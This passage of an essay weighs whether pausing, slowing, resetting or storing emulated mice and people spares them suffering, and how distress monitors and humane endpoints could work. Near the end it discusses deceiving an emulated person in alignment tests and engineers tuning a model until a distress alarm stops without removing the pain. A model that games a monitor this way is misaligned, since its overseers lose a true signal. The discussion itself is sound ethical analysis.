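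Anyone who counts every run needs a way to tell one run from two. Bostrom imagines running a mind on a computer made of copper wires, then splitting each wire lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Before the split, if one half of a wire were blocked, the current would flow through the other half. Afterwards, the halves could respond independently to different inputs. He concludes that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, even though the same signals flow as before. If the halves of the circuit rejoin after every elementary operation, there is still only one mind, because a single logic gate is much too simple to have an experience.

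The 600 restarts seem to pass this test, because the operators could give the 300th episode a different input without changing the 299th. Two separate computers running the experiment in lockstep would double the mouse's pain, but a single computer that duplicated each logic gate to guard against faults, and combined the results before the next operation, would not.

Bostrom suggests that a run on unreliable components might contain a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one. He imagines a run in which each logic gate only tends to give the right output, but by luck every gate gives it throughout. He thinks it would be arbitrary to draw a sharp line at some degree of reliability. The pain would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has it than when two do. Ordinary processors are so reliable that this would hardly change the count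 for the mouse.

### The case for counting repeats less

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines Alice, who is 21 and dying but can have her brain scanned in time. Her emulation could live out a good life in a closed simulated world with no effect on anything outside. Kent asks whether running that same life N times is as valuable as giving one life each to N different people, and describes two ways of saying no. According to *replication futility*, the repeats add nothing. According to *replication inferiority*, N runs of Alice's life are worth less than N different lives. He finds replication inferiority, the weaker view, hard to avoid, and sees little reason to care whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another.

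In support of futility, Kent points out that if consciousness depends only on how information is processed, the number of times a machine physically carries out the processing arguably shouldn't matter. This is a problem for people who think slowing is harmless because a slow run carries out the same computation as a fast one, since an identical second run does too. To count both runs, they have to say that pain belongs to each performance of the computation. That is reasonable, but it means that a physical fact about the machine matters, and they have to explain why the number of runs counts when the length of a run doesn't. The best answer is probably that a second run adds more of the events that make up the pain, whereas an idle wait adds none.

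Kent also wonders whether one performance clearly differs from several, since we could describe each wire in a computer as a bundle of thinner parallel wires. Bostrom's point about insulation gives a usable answer, because the thinner wires can't act independently.

Kent's intuition is also less persuasive for pain than for happiness. He thinks a universe with a billion identical Alices is less interesting, and less good to have created, than one with a billion different people. Monotony might well make a good thing less worth creating, but it is hard to see how it could make agony less worth preventing. He also suggests that it may be unjust to give Alice many lives and other people none, but that is no reason to discount the pain of a single mouse that lives through the same bad second 600 times.

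An operator who can't decide between the two ways of counting could weight each by its probability. If p is the probability that identical experiences count once, the expected distress from 600 restarts at the seven-minute mark is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 600 seconds. At p = 0.2 that is 480.2 seconds, twice as much as in the complete test. The restarts involve less expected distress than the complete test only if p is greater than 360/599, or about 60 per cent. Kent's arguments don't justify that much confidence in Unification, given how implausible it is for pain.

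### Runs that are nearly identical

A laboratory would rarely have reason to repeat an identical run. The same saved state with the same inputs and random numbers produces the same data, so a second run would only confirm that the computer was still working. To learn something new, the researchers would have to change something, such as the dose of a simulated drug or the pitch of a tone.

Two runs from one saved state stay identical until their inputs first differ. Suppose each of the 600 episodes plays a different tone after 0.4 seconds, and the mouse's experience differs from then on. The first 0.4 seconds are the same every time and the remaining 0.6 seconds are not. Even someone who counts identical experiences once must then count

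0.4 + 600 × 0.6 = 360.4 seconds of distress,

instead of one second. If the researchers also use new random numbers from the first update, the runs may differ almost from the start, and the total approaches 600.

Someone who counts identical experiences only once could extend the rule to nearly identical ones, and Kent thinks consistency requires this. It would be bizarre if a worthless repeat of Alice's life gained full value just because one spot in her visual field was briefly a different shade. So if exact repeats count for less, close copies should too. This requires defining how close is close enough, and Kent does not have a satisfactory definition. He asks whether one worker ant's life differs significantly from another's, and asks the same about cows, sheep and flatworms. He also warns that people could use such a measure to dehumanise groups they dislike.

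Living laboratory mice are a more immediate problem for the view that suffering counts for less when it resembles other suffering. Researchers often use inbred strains whose members are almost genetically identical, keep them in identical cages and put them through identical tests. Hardly anyone thinks that the fortieth mouse's pain matters less because it resembles the pain of the previous 39. Anyone who discounts the fortieth run of an emulated mouse for that reason would need to explain why the living mouse's pain should not be discounted too.

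### Does forgetting the pain make it less bad?

A reset also erases the emulation's memory of the episode. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues, shows how much the memory of a pain can differ from the pain itself. In one trial, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

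The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter trial plus half a minute of milder pain, so it was worse to live through. Most of the students still preferred it afterward, apparently because its milder ending led them to remember it more favorably.

A reset erases an emulation's memory of pain but doesn't undo the pain it experienced. If the experimenters had put a human emulation through the 90-second trial and then reloaded a state from before it began, the emulation would not remember the cold water or object to another trial, even though it had kept its hand in the water for 90 simulated seconds.

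Forgetting can still prevent suffering that the memory would cause later. A living mouse that has been shocked in a particular cage will often freeze in fear when put back there. If the laboratory runs its shock test in consecutive pieces, the emulated mouse may spend the quiet minutes dreading another shock, and a reset after the first shock would spare it that dread. The benefit depends on what the operators would otherwise have run. If they would have stopped the mouse for good after the shock, it would have felt no later fear anyway.

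Erasing the memory also removes a source of evidence about what the emulation has gone through. Suppose the laboratory restarts a human emulation 600 times from a state saved one minute after its pain began, and lets the last episode run long enough for the emulation to be asked how long it has been in pain and to answer. It will say about a minute, as it would have in the first episode.

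## What does a pause spare an emulation, and what can it cost?

Unlike a reset, a pause leaves the emulation's memory intact, but it also leaves the rest of the state unchanged, so it gives the emulation no rest. An animal recovers while it sleeps. Adenosine, for example, builds up in the waking brain and makes the animal sleepy, and its level drops during sleep. In a paused emulation, the number that represents adenosine doesn't change. If the operators pause an emulated mouse when it is exhausted and its paw hurts, then resume the run a month later, the mouse will be just as exhausted and its paw will hurt just as much.

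A pause gives an emulation no rest. Suppose a firm runs a human emulation at speed 1 from nine to five, pauses it overnight and resumes it the next morning. The emulation goes straight from one working day to the next, so by the end of the third it will have been awake for at least 24 hours, all of them at work. To let it recover, the firm has to simulate about eight hours of sleep for every 16 hours awake. At the speed of the Fudan run, 1/120, one night's sleep would take 40 days.

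General anaesthesia seems closer to a pause, because patients often feel that they woke up the moment after they went under. But their bodies keep changing while they are under, so they may wake in more pain or in less. A paused emulation neither heals nor gets worse. Unlike anaesthesia, which wears off unless somebody keeps giving the drugs, a pause also lasts until somebody ends it.

In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg suggests that virtual painkillers could work far better than real ones, because modellers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Unlike a pause, this would let an emulated mouse keep running, so it could eat, sleep and recover. It wouldn't prevent fear or boredom, and researchers studying pain couldn't use it.

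### Why a break can make a noise worse

For living people, a break can make an unpleasant experience worse. In *Interrupted Consumption*, Nelson and Meyvis (2008) describe six studies of interrupted experiences, including noises, songs and sessions in a massage chair. Breaks made pleasant experiences more enjoyable and unpleasant ones more irritating. Yet people chose breaks in the unpleasant experiences and avoided them in the pleasant ones.

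*Commercials make TV more enjoyable*, an article in Maclean's, reports that people who listened to a vacuum cleaner found the noise worse after a break. In a related experiment, 87 students watched an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, half with commercials and half without. Those who saw the commercials preferred *Taxi* to another sitcom, *Happy Days*, while the others preferred *Happy Days*. Leif Nelson's explanation for such results was that people adapt to an experience while it lasts, and a break lets some of that adaptation fade. These experiences were all far milder than severe pain, so the effect might be different there.

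A simple model shows why a pause shouldn't have this effect. Suppose a listener's irritation at a noise starts at 10 and halves with every minute of listening, and the listener loses half of their adaptation in each minute of silence. After two minutes of noise the irritation is 2.5, so the listener has adapted by 7.5. A minute of silence halves the adaptation to 3.75, so when the noise returns, the irritation is 10 − 3.75 = 6.25.

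| After two minutes of noise | Irritation when the third minute begins | Total irritation in the third minute |
|---|---|---|
| The noise continues | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| One simulated minute of silence | 6.25 | 4.5 |
| A pause of any length | 2.5 | 1.8 |

An emulation adapts to pain through changes in its neurons and synapses. A pause preserves those changes, so the pain after the pause is no worse than it would have been without it. For the same reason, the pause brings no relief. A human emulation that asked for a break from pain and got a pause would feel the pain continue without a gap.

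### What can change during a pause

An emulation does not suffer while it is paused, unless it can feel a state that the machine stores but does not update. If the operators resume the same run unchanged, the pause will only have delayed its suffering, so the benefit depends on what someone changes before the run resumes.

Suppose a fault in an emulated mouse will distress it for 100 simulated hours, and its makers need a year to write a remedy. At speed 1, the distress will end in about four days, long before the remedy is ready. At speed 0.01, the mouse will go through 87.6 hours of distress before the remedy is ready, which can then spare it only the last 12.4. If the makers pause the run as soon as the distress begins, they can spare it almost all 100 hours.

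Engineers could also use a pause to improve the mouse's surroundings. *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, George Dvorsky's Gizmodo report on a talk by Sandberg, raises the possibility that virtual worlds will bore the minds inside them. If a better cage took six months to build, engineers could leave the mouse paused until the new cage was ready, sparing it those months in the bad one.

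### Storing an emulation instead of deleting it

Deleting the mouse would also spare it the 100 hours, and no remedy would be needed. But death usually does more harm than that suggests, as Sandberg explains in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. Dying may involve suffering, and it always ends experience and identity irreversibly. An emulation, however, can have what he calls "partial deaths". If an accident destroys it and its operators restore it from a backup, it loses only the memories formed since the backup, which seems less bad. By this standard, the mouse suffers a partial death each time a laboratory resets it after a one-second episode, because it loses its memory of that second.

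Storing an emulation avoids the irreversible part of death as long as the record survives and someone is able and willing to restart it. Bostrom and Shulman compare becoming an emulation to waking from a coma, and think the person could survive in the same sense. But a stored emulation that nobody ever restarts loses as much of its future as one that is deleted.

Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers keep enough information to reconstruct the most advanced current AI systems, which are not emulations. People could then try to revive these systems later and improve their existence. Ideally, developers would save the full state of each running copy when they end it. If that is too expensive, they could save what they need to recompute the state exactly, such as the trained model, the random seeds and the users' keystrokes. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be reasonable to spend about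 0.1 per cent of the budget on such storage. It would also let people compensate an AI later for safety restrictions they had imposed on it.

Recomputing an emulation's state is cheaper than saving it, but it means rerunning any suffering that led to that state. To recompute the state in which the mouse's ten-minute test ended, the laboratory would have to run the test again, including the four minutes of distress. Anyone who counts repeated runs as additional suffering should therefore prefer to save the final state. That is manageable for one test. But if the laboratory restarts the mouse 600 times with different tones, each episode ends in a different state, and saving them all would take between 42 and 4,200 terabytes on Schons's estimate of their size. A mouse seems unlikely to lose enough with each discarded second to justify the expense.

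Storing an emulation instead of deleting it also leaves it open to theft. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, warns that people could illicitly copy emulations without being detected. Bostrom and Shulman think that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. A thief who restarted a stored emulation could make it suffer far more than its original operators did.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will eventually restart the emulation in good conditions and a 1 per cent chance that someone will do so in bad ones. Counting only the emulation's own welfare, storage is then better than deletion unless the bad outcome would be more than ten times as bad as the good one would be good. A thief could make it that bad by running a thousand copies, even if that seems unlikely with a single restart. Encrypting the saved state and dividing the key among several custodians would make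 theft harder, but it would also make a good restart less likely, because a custodian might lose part of the key or refuse to use it.

### Emulations that come out damaged

The choice between storage and deletion is especially difficult for emulations that don't work properly. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he argues that if we may not switch off a human patient, we may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. This could leave researchers with many emulated "patients" that use a lot of resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

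Storing a patient takes only a disk, while running it takes a supercomputer. Sandberg considers it uncertain whether researchers could store these emulations while they tried to make a better version. I think the decision should depend on how the patient is doing. If it is in constant distress that nobody can treat, storage stops the distress and keeps later treatment possible. But storage takes away a life worth having from a patient who is confused but mostly content. Few people would accept keeping a contented patient with dementia under anaesthesia to save on nursing costs.

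A cure may also require more than the stored state. If the scan missed some of the brain's connections, the state doesn't contain them, and scanning will most likely have destroyed the original brain. Researchers should therefore keep the raw scans as well, in case better software can find connections the first version missed. They could use the scans to build a second, healthier emulation. But it would have none of the memories the damaged one had formed, so replacing the damaged one with it would be a partial death at best.

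Repairing the damaged emulation directly would preserve more of those memories, but someone has to judge whether the repair is an improvement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. That would work for a human emulation that was healthy at first and developed a fault later, but one damaged in the initial scan has no healthy earlier state to consult.

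### What a worm, a mouse and a person can lose

Some of the harms of a pause have little to do with suffering, and they differ greatly between species. Laboratories already do something similar to living *C. elegans* worms by freezing them in liquid nitrogen and thawing them years later, although many die. A worm has no plans and, as far as anyone knows, no companions it would miss, so a long pause probably doesn't harm an emulated worm, provided somebody eventually resumes the run. Ars Technica predicts that people will worry little about the moral status of emulated worms and insects, since even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates. But the lack of legal protection doesn't show that worms can't suffer.

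A mouse can lose more from a pause, mainly if the operators pause it without its companions. A mother mouse nurses her pups for about three weeks. If the operators of a virtual colony paused only the mother for that long, she would resume to find her pups weaned. Pausing the whole colony would avoid this. Nothing in a closed simulation depends on the date outside, so if everything in it stops together, it shouldn't matter to the mouse whether the pause lasts a day or a century.

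A human emulation will usually care about people outside the simulation, whose lives continue while it is paused. If its operators pause it for ten years, it loses ten years with its children, although it feels no time pass. Slowing has the same effect more gradually. At speed 1/120, a friend outside ages by a year in about three of the emulation's days. After eight months of the emulation's life, 80 years have passed outside and almost everyone it knew there is dead.

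The emulation also has no say while it is stopped. Chomanski adapts a definition of vulnerability by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. A person is vulnerable if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from someone else, who is free to withhold it. A paused emulation needs running time and can't ask for it. Chomanski notes that airline passengers also depend on other people to survive, but they choose to. An emulation's makers impose this dependence on it before it exists, and the dependence may last for the emulation's whole life.

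Chomanski treats such vulnerability as a matter of degree. It is less severe if several independent parties could supply what the person needs, or if each has less freedom to refuse. For a human emulation that agrees to a pause, the operators could give a copy of the saved state to an outside trustee and set a restart date in advance. The pause would then end by default, as anaesthesia does. An automatic restart would be a bad idea for an emulated mouse paused while in distress, because the mouse might resume before anyone had removed the cause.

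### Does a human emulation have a right to live in real time?

Dvorsky proposes that human emulations should have a right not to be shut down against their will, and BioEdge asks whether they could demand to be run from time to time. An operator could satisfy both demands by running an emulation at a millionth of natural speed. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg therefore raises the possibility that human emulations have a stronger right, to live in real time.

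Sandberg argues, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Random Rights Are Bad*, that human rights typically depend on dealings with other people and with institutions. An emulation that runs much faster or slower than they do can't take part, so it needs access to real-time interaction. Contact with other emulations isn't enough to make it an equal citizen, because the physical world affects the virtual one far more than the reverse. For example, if a government held a month-long public consultation on closing a data centre, a community of emulations running there at speed 1/120 would have six subjective hours to respond.

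The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the post, objects that such rights can harm the people they are supposed to protect. If the law gave every diner a waiter, a tablecloth and a window seat, food trucks would close and people would have to eat at expensive restaurants. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so requiring speed 1 could make an emulation that would otherwise run at a thousandth of that speed about a thousand times more expensive. Far fewer emulations might then get to live.

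Commenters on Hanson's post replied that people can waive a right. A diner can decline free drinks, and someone with a right not to live in isolation may still move to a remote island. Hanson agrees that nobody should force emulations into lives they didn't choose. He and the commenters therefore disagree less than the diner analogy suggests, since emulations that could waive the right could still choose cheap, slow lives.

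However, a waiver needs an expiry date. Hanson expects emulations to negotiate the terms of a new copy's life before making the copy, but the copy may later change its mind. At a thousandth of natural speed, it would need almost three hours to object in a sentence that normally takes ten seconds, and while paused it couldn't object at all.

A right to some real-time interaction would also cost much less than a right to run at speed 1 all the time. An emulation at speed 1/120 experiences 1.4 hours a week. If its operators ran it at speed 1 for one hour a week and at 1/120 for the rest, it would experience about 2.4 hours. On Hanson's assumption about costs, running it this way would cost about 70 per cent more, whereas running it at speed 1 throughout would cost 120 times as much. Many slow emulations could take turns on one fast machine and use their hour to talk to their families. The Fudan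 machines couldn't have offered this, because they couldn't run their model at speed 1 even for a minute. A strict right to real-time contact would in effect forbid creating human emulations on such hardware.

### The slowest lives

Some emulations might run slowly enough to make even a weekly conversation seem extravagant. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports an estimate that Hanson made for a book about an economy of emulated people. The cost of running an emulation has two main parts, memory and computing. Memory costs about the same amount, M, at any speed, while the cost of computing rises in proportion to speed. If computing costs C at speed 1, the total is

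M + C × s.

When computing makes up most of the cost, halving the speed nearly halves the total. When computing makes up half the cost, halving the speed saves only a quarter, and at a tenth of that speed, halving it again saves less than 5 per cent. Hanson concluded that the slowest emulations would run at about s = M/C. He put this speed at 10⁻¹⁰, within a range of 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶, using estimates of the brain's memory and computing power and hardware prices at the time.

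| Run speed | Wall-clock time for one simulated second | Simulated time in 1,000 years | Simulated time since the universe began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 11.6 days | 8.8 hours | 13,800 years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 317 years | 3.2 seconds | 1.4 years |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.2 million years | 0.3 milliseconds | 1.2 hours |

(Grace gives a thousand years as the upper figure for the age of the universe, but a millionth of 13.8 billion years is 13,800 years.)

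Grace observes that at these rates "immortality looks a lot like dying". Even if the emulation economy lasted for a thousand years, a person at the middle speed would experience about three seconds of it. Someone might choose this to see the distant future, but a person whose operators slowed them to save money would lose everyone they knew within seconds of their own experience.

For an emulation in pain, a complete pause is better than running so slowly that it feels three seconds of pain over a thousand years. The pause spares it those three seconds. It also avoids the risk that, if clock time matters in itself and the waits count, they are as bad as a thousand years of pain.

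## Does slowing mainly give overseers time to act?

A pause helps an emulation in distress only once somebody has noticed the distress and stopped the run. The *detection delay*, L, is the wall-clock time from the start of the distress to the stop. During that delay the emulation goes through

s × L

simulated seconds of distress. This follows from the definition of run speed, and the worked figures below are illustrations that come from no published study.

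Suppose operators take five minutes to notice that an emulated mouse is in distress and stop the run. In simulated time, the mouse will have been in distress for five minutes at speed 1, 3 seconds at speed 0.01, and about three and a half days at speed 1,000. If subjective time is the right measure, this is a good reason to run emulations slowly and a stronger reason not to run them very fast.

If clock time matters instead, the pain lasts five minutes at every speed and slowing gains nothing. (If idle waits don't count, a machine slowed to 0.01 by waiting adds only 3 seconds of pain.)

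### A short test may end before anyone reacts

The ten-minute test distresses the mouse only during the last four minutes, or 240 simulated seconds. At speed 1, an operator who needs five minutes to react can't spare the mouse any of this distress. Slowing the run helps only below speed 240/300, or 0.8.

| Run speed | Distress that would go on indefinitely, stopped after 5 minutes | The mouse test, simulated time in distress | The mouse test, clock time in distress |
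|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 days | 240 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| 1 | 300 seconds | 240 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 1/32 | 9.4 seconds | 9.4 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 0.01 | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |

Slowing can also make the delay longer. If the laboratory starts the test at 9 a.m. at speed 1, the distress begins six minutes later, when everyone is at work. At speed 0.01, it begins at 7 p.m. and lasts until 1.40 a.m. If the staff go home at six, nobody stops the run, and the mouse goes through all 240 seconds of distress. The lower speed helps only if the laboratory also pays for an evening shift.

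Some signs of distress take time to appear inside the simulation, and slowing doesn't shorten that time. If a sign takes a simulated seconds to appear and people then take r wall-clock seconds to react, the delay is a/s + r, so the exposure is

s × (a/s + r) = a + s × r.

If the operators detect distress from the mouse's main stress hormone, which takes 15 simulated minutes to peak, and then need five real minutes to react, the mouse is in distress for 1,200 simulated seconds at speed 1 and 903 at speed 0.01. Running a hundred times slower cuts the exposure by only about a quarter. In real time, the slower mouse's distress lasts more than 25 hours.

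Movement is hard to judge at low speed for a similar reason. At speed 0.01, a flinch that takes a fifth of a second lasts 20 seconds on the screen, and a person watching live would see an almost motionless mouse. The software could replay the movement at its natural pace, but to show three seconds of it, the machine has to simulate those three seconds first.

### Making the run wait for the check

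Operators can limit the exposure without lowering the run speed if the program pauses until each check is complete. In an *automatic stop*, software inspects the mouse's state every 0.1 simulated seconds, or every 1,000 updates, and halts the run if it finds a sign of distress. Any sign it finds has existed for at most 0.1 simulated seconds, whether the run speed is 0.01 or 1,000. A slow check delays the laboratory but doesn't prolong the mouse's distress, because no updates happen until the check finishes.

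The obvious drawback is false alarms. If one in a thousand of the complete test's 6,000 checks gives a false alarm, the run will halt about six times, and at five minutes per alarm, investigating them will take about half an hour. A laboratory under pressure might respond by making the check less sensitive.

In a *scheduled review*, the run pauses after every d simulated seconds until a person has looked at the record and approved the next stretch. If the reviewer always recognises distress, the mouse can't be in distress for longer than d. If each review independently misses it with probability m, distress that begins just after a review lasts on average

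d × (1 + m + m² + …) = d/(1 − m).

With a review every minute and one miss in five, that is 75 simulated seconds. (If the distress begins at a random moment between reviews, the average is half a minute less.)

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise a certain kind of distress at one review will probably miss it at the next. Suppose that in 10 per cent of cases the mouse's distress gives no sign that any reviewer could recognise. Those cases alone add an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 seconds of distress per test, and more frequent reviews can't reduce this.

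Slowed runs and scheduled reviews take about the same time if they provide the same protection. To limit distress to 3 simulated seconds with five-minute reviews, the laboratory needs 200 reviews, which take 16 hours and 40 minutes. Running the test at speed 0.01 takes just as long, and also limits distress to 3 simulated seconds if a watcher needs five minutes to react. We would expect this if slowing a run amounts to adding many short pauses.

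But pausing for review has two practical advantages. If the reviewer is late, a paused mouse waits in a stopped simulation, whereas a slowed mouse stays in distress until the reviewer arrives. The laboratory can also schedule its reviews for when they matter, for example by skipping most of the calm six minutes and checking every few seconds after that.

Slowing is still useful when people must watch live and can't easily pause the run. For instance, on a supercomputer that other groups are waiting to use, researchers might lose their slot if the job halted for every review. If they will tolerate at most E simulated seconds of distress and need L seconds to react, they should keep the speed below E/L. For 10 seconds of distress and a five-minute delay, the limit is 1/30 of real time. The Fudan run, at 1/120, was well below that.

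### What would count as a sign of distress?

All these methods assume that distress shows. If it doesn't, the delay has no end and slowing only spreads the distress out.

Animal researchers have spent decades looking for signs they can use to decide when to end a study. The NC3Rs, the UK's national centre for reducing and refining animal research, lists several in *Humane endpoints*, including body temperature, weight, blood oxygen and how much an animal explores. In mice bred to develop Huntington's disease, researchers found that less exploring, more drinking and changes in how the animals hang and jump reliably accompany the decline. They can therefore end a study when those signs appear, before the advanced disease or death that earlier studies waited for.

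The best signs are specific enough for a machine to read. RSPCA (2013) describes a safety test of a cancer drug that sent some mice into shock. Implanted chips transmitted their temperatures, and staff found that a 2 °C drop was a good point to step in. *Humane endpoints*, a list from the Norwegian organisation Norecopa, includes automated monitoring of breathing rate in mice with lung cancer.

An emulated mouse might have none of these signs. Temperature and breathing exist in the simulation only if somebody modelled them, and a simulation of the cortex alone, like the one on Fugaku, has no body, so it can't show reduced exploration. In the UK, according to the Home Office's *Guidance on the operation of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* (2014), researchers who use drugs that paralyse an animal's muscles must combine them with anaesthesia. A paralysed animal can be in agony without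 moving, and so can an emulation without a body, if it can be in agony at all.

However, researchers can read every variable in an emulation. They could record brain activity in living mice during procedures that regulators have already approved, train software to recognise the activity that accompanies pain and disappears with a painkiller, and look for the same activity in the emulation. This would be better than watching nerve impulses from an injured paw, because those impulses still reach the spinal cord when an animal is unconscious. It would also let them develop most of the test without hurting an emulation.

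To trust the result, overseers need a reason to think that the same activity comes with the same experience. *Digital Suffering* (Saad, 2023) summarises a strategy that Saad and Adam Bradley call Access Monitor Prevent, which relies on David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons give you a silicon copy of part of your brain and a switch between the copy and the original. If flipping the switch changed your experience, you would never notice, because the two parts do exactly the same thing. Chalmers finds it so implausible that you would miss such a change that he concludes your experience would stay the same. If he is right, activity that means pain in a living mouse also means pain in a faithful emulation.

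The argument doesn't help with brain states that no living mouse has ever been in, and early emulations will probably have many. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe this problem using an imaginary human emulation called Emma. Her developers could watch for states known to accompany pain in people, but for much of her training her brain is so unlike a normal one that neuroscientists might not be able to interpret it. For the mouse, the safest response is to treat unfamiliar activity as a reason to stop, since nobody can tell whether it is harmless.

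Bradley and Saad also point out that a developer has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is different from preventing suffering. I think this is the most likely way for a sign to fail. Engineers who want fewer interruptions will adjust the model until the alarm stops, and they may remove whatever triggers the alarm without removing the pain. They could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because a model that halts less often will seem to work better. To guard against this, the laboratory could hide one sign from the engineers and have someone else compare it with the official alarm.

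### What animal laboratories already do

A *humane endpoint* is a planned point at which researchers step in to end or reduce an animal's suffering. The October 2024 online version of the Home Office's guidance defines it through "clear, predictable and irreversible criteria" for stopping a procedure before the animal suffers unauthorised or scientifically unjustified harm. NC3Rs advises researchers to choose the criteria when they design an experiment, test them in a small pilot study if necessary, and revise them as they learn.

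An emulation needs a different criterion for when to stop. In animal studies, reaching the endpoint often means killing the animal, so it makes sense to wait for a sign that it won't recover. RSPCA's *Humane Endpoints* notes that staff can also relieve the animal's pain or remove it from the study, but even these steps may spoil the experiment. Pausing an emulated mouse doesn't spoil the experiment, so its operators can pause it at a weak or ambiguous sign that would never justify killing a living mouse.

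UK law also requires researchers to stop as soon as a procedure has achieved its purpose. This may be the most valuable rule for an emulation, because it reduces the number of simulated seconds. If the researchers have their answer after 90 seconds of the mouse's distress, they have no reason to simulate the other 150.

In *The Interests of Digital Minds* (2018), Bostrom suggests that something like Britain's system for regulating animal research might guide research on digital creatures. Under that system, the project, the researcher and the establishment each need a licence, and every establishment has an ethical review body. Researchers must follow the Three Rs: replacement (use methods without animals where possible), reduction (use fewer animals) and refinement (cause less suffering). Bostrom warns against copying the rules unchanged, because digital minds may differ from animals in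 important ways.

In the mouse test, replacement could mean using a model with too little of the brain to feel pain, or reanalysing data from an earlier run. Reduction would have to limit restarts and simulated seconds of distress, since the number of emulated mice is a poor measure of how much distress they experience. Refinement could mean using a milder threat or a virtual painkiller.

The Home Office currently tells researchers to use a scientifically satisfactory alternative to animals wherever one exists, and mentions computer models (*in silico* methods) as a possibility. The law protects living vertebrates and cephalopods, and counts an animal as living until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. An emulated mouse has no circulation and almost certainly falls outside the law. Researchers would therefore have to use a good enough emulation in place of a living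 mouse, and the law would not restrict what they did to it.

Rules written for animals would also need new units. If an animal suffers more than its licence allows, the researchers must tell the Home Office as soon as possible, which may authorise a higher limit for up to 14 days while it reviews the case. Fourteen days on the laboratory's calendar would be 38 years for a mouse emulation run at speed 1,000 and about 3.4 hours for one run at speed 0.01. Any limit meant to protect an emulation should be in simulated time, although regulators and courts will still need calendar deadlines for their own work.

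These precautions take a lot of effort to protect a program that may feel nothing. Like Sandberg, Bostrom thinks the uncertainty calls for caution, and he compares ignoring it to fumigating a sealed building after hearing what might be a knock from inside. The comparison supports precautions that take little effort more clearly than demanding ones, and an automatic stop would take little effort once somebody had found a sign worth checking.

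### Who checks the laboratory?

A stop rule offers little protection if the people who want the data can disable it. The five main roles responsible for any group of laboratory animals include the licence holders, the welfare officer and the vet, and the Home Office requires at least three different people to fill them. A laboratory with an emulated mouse could likewise give someone outside the research team the power to resume a paused run.

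Chomanski doubts that such arrangements are reliable. He considers licensing the people who create emulations, monitoring them and punishing abuse, and observes that imperfect people would run all three. Interest groups could take over the licensing. There is little solid evidence that ethical review boards protect research subjects. The US Animal Welfare Act leaves out laboratory rats and mice, the animals researchers use most, so a law modelled on it might leave out emulated mice too.

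For human emulations, Chomanski prefers competition. They could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose which country to be citizens of. An emulated mouse can't do either, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give people a financial reason to look for abuse, but also to hope for it. Chomanski thinks companies selling liability insurance to laboratories might help limit that problem.

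A lawsuit would come too late to shorten a five-minute delay, but insurers that had to pay damages might refuse to cover laboratories without automatic stops, much as they ask for sprinklers in warehouses. The outsiders would also need evidence, because a mouse emulation can suffer on a rented server without anyone noticing. The right to sue would therefore achieve little unless laboratories had to keep records and show them to somebody. Chomanski also worries that countries might compete for research by narrowing what counts as abuse, and says he isn't sure how to prevent it.

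### When the purpose of a test is distress

Emulated people raise a harder problem, because their makers may have safety reasons to distress them. In Bradley and Saad's example, an imaginary company called OpenMind makes an emulated person, Emma, and wants to be sure her goals are compatible with human interests before it sells her services. Its engineers expose her to social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals stay compatible. A rule that paused the run at the first sign of distress would end each test before the engineers learned anything from it.

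The company also lets Emma believe that she has escaped into the real world, to find out what she would do there. A human emulation is probably the best detector of its own distress, and a laboratory could give it a button that stops the run. But if Emma had such a button, she would know that she was still in a simulation.

Even protections that look harmless can conflict with fair treatment. The software has to read Emma's mental states constantly to catch distress early. Bradley and Saad count constant monitoring without consent among the ten wrongs her makers commit. A laboratory could reduce the conflict by telling a human emulation which signals it reads for welfare purposes and reading no others. However, safety researchers may want to know what she thinks when she believes nobody is watching. The mouse is a much easier case because it presumably doesn't care about privacy.

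Bradley and Saad mention two other remedies. OpenMind could disable Emma's pain centre, but this would probably impair her ability to function. It could also appoint a welfare officer to defend her interests. Bradley and Saad think an officer may well be necessary but would be far from enough, because the company can't guarantee how other institutions and customers will treat her.

An officer reviewing Emma's run by hand would be far too slow. At one stage she lives through about 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years. If a single copy did all of this, it would run at about five million times natural speed, and Emma would live through more than 47 subjective years during a five-minute delay in stopping it. Reviewing her once per simulated day would take more than three and a half billion reviews. Only an automatic stop could protect her at such speeds, but much of her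 training puts her in states where nobody knows what should trigger it.

This doesn't show that safety tests on human emulations are always wrong. Bradley and Saad say it may be possible to align such a being ethically, but they see a strong presumption against creating one until someone has worked out how. A laboratory that ran a distressing safety test could at least state beforehand how much distress the test required and stop once it had its answer, as researchers must in experiments on mice.

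### A run plan for the mouse test

Suppose the researchers want to know how the emulated mouse behaves under threat. They expect to see this in the first two minutes of the distressing part, and they want five runs with different random numbers. They have a sign of distress that works in living mice.

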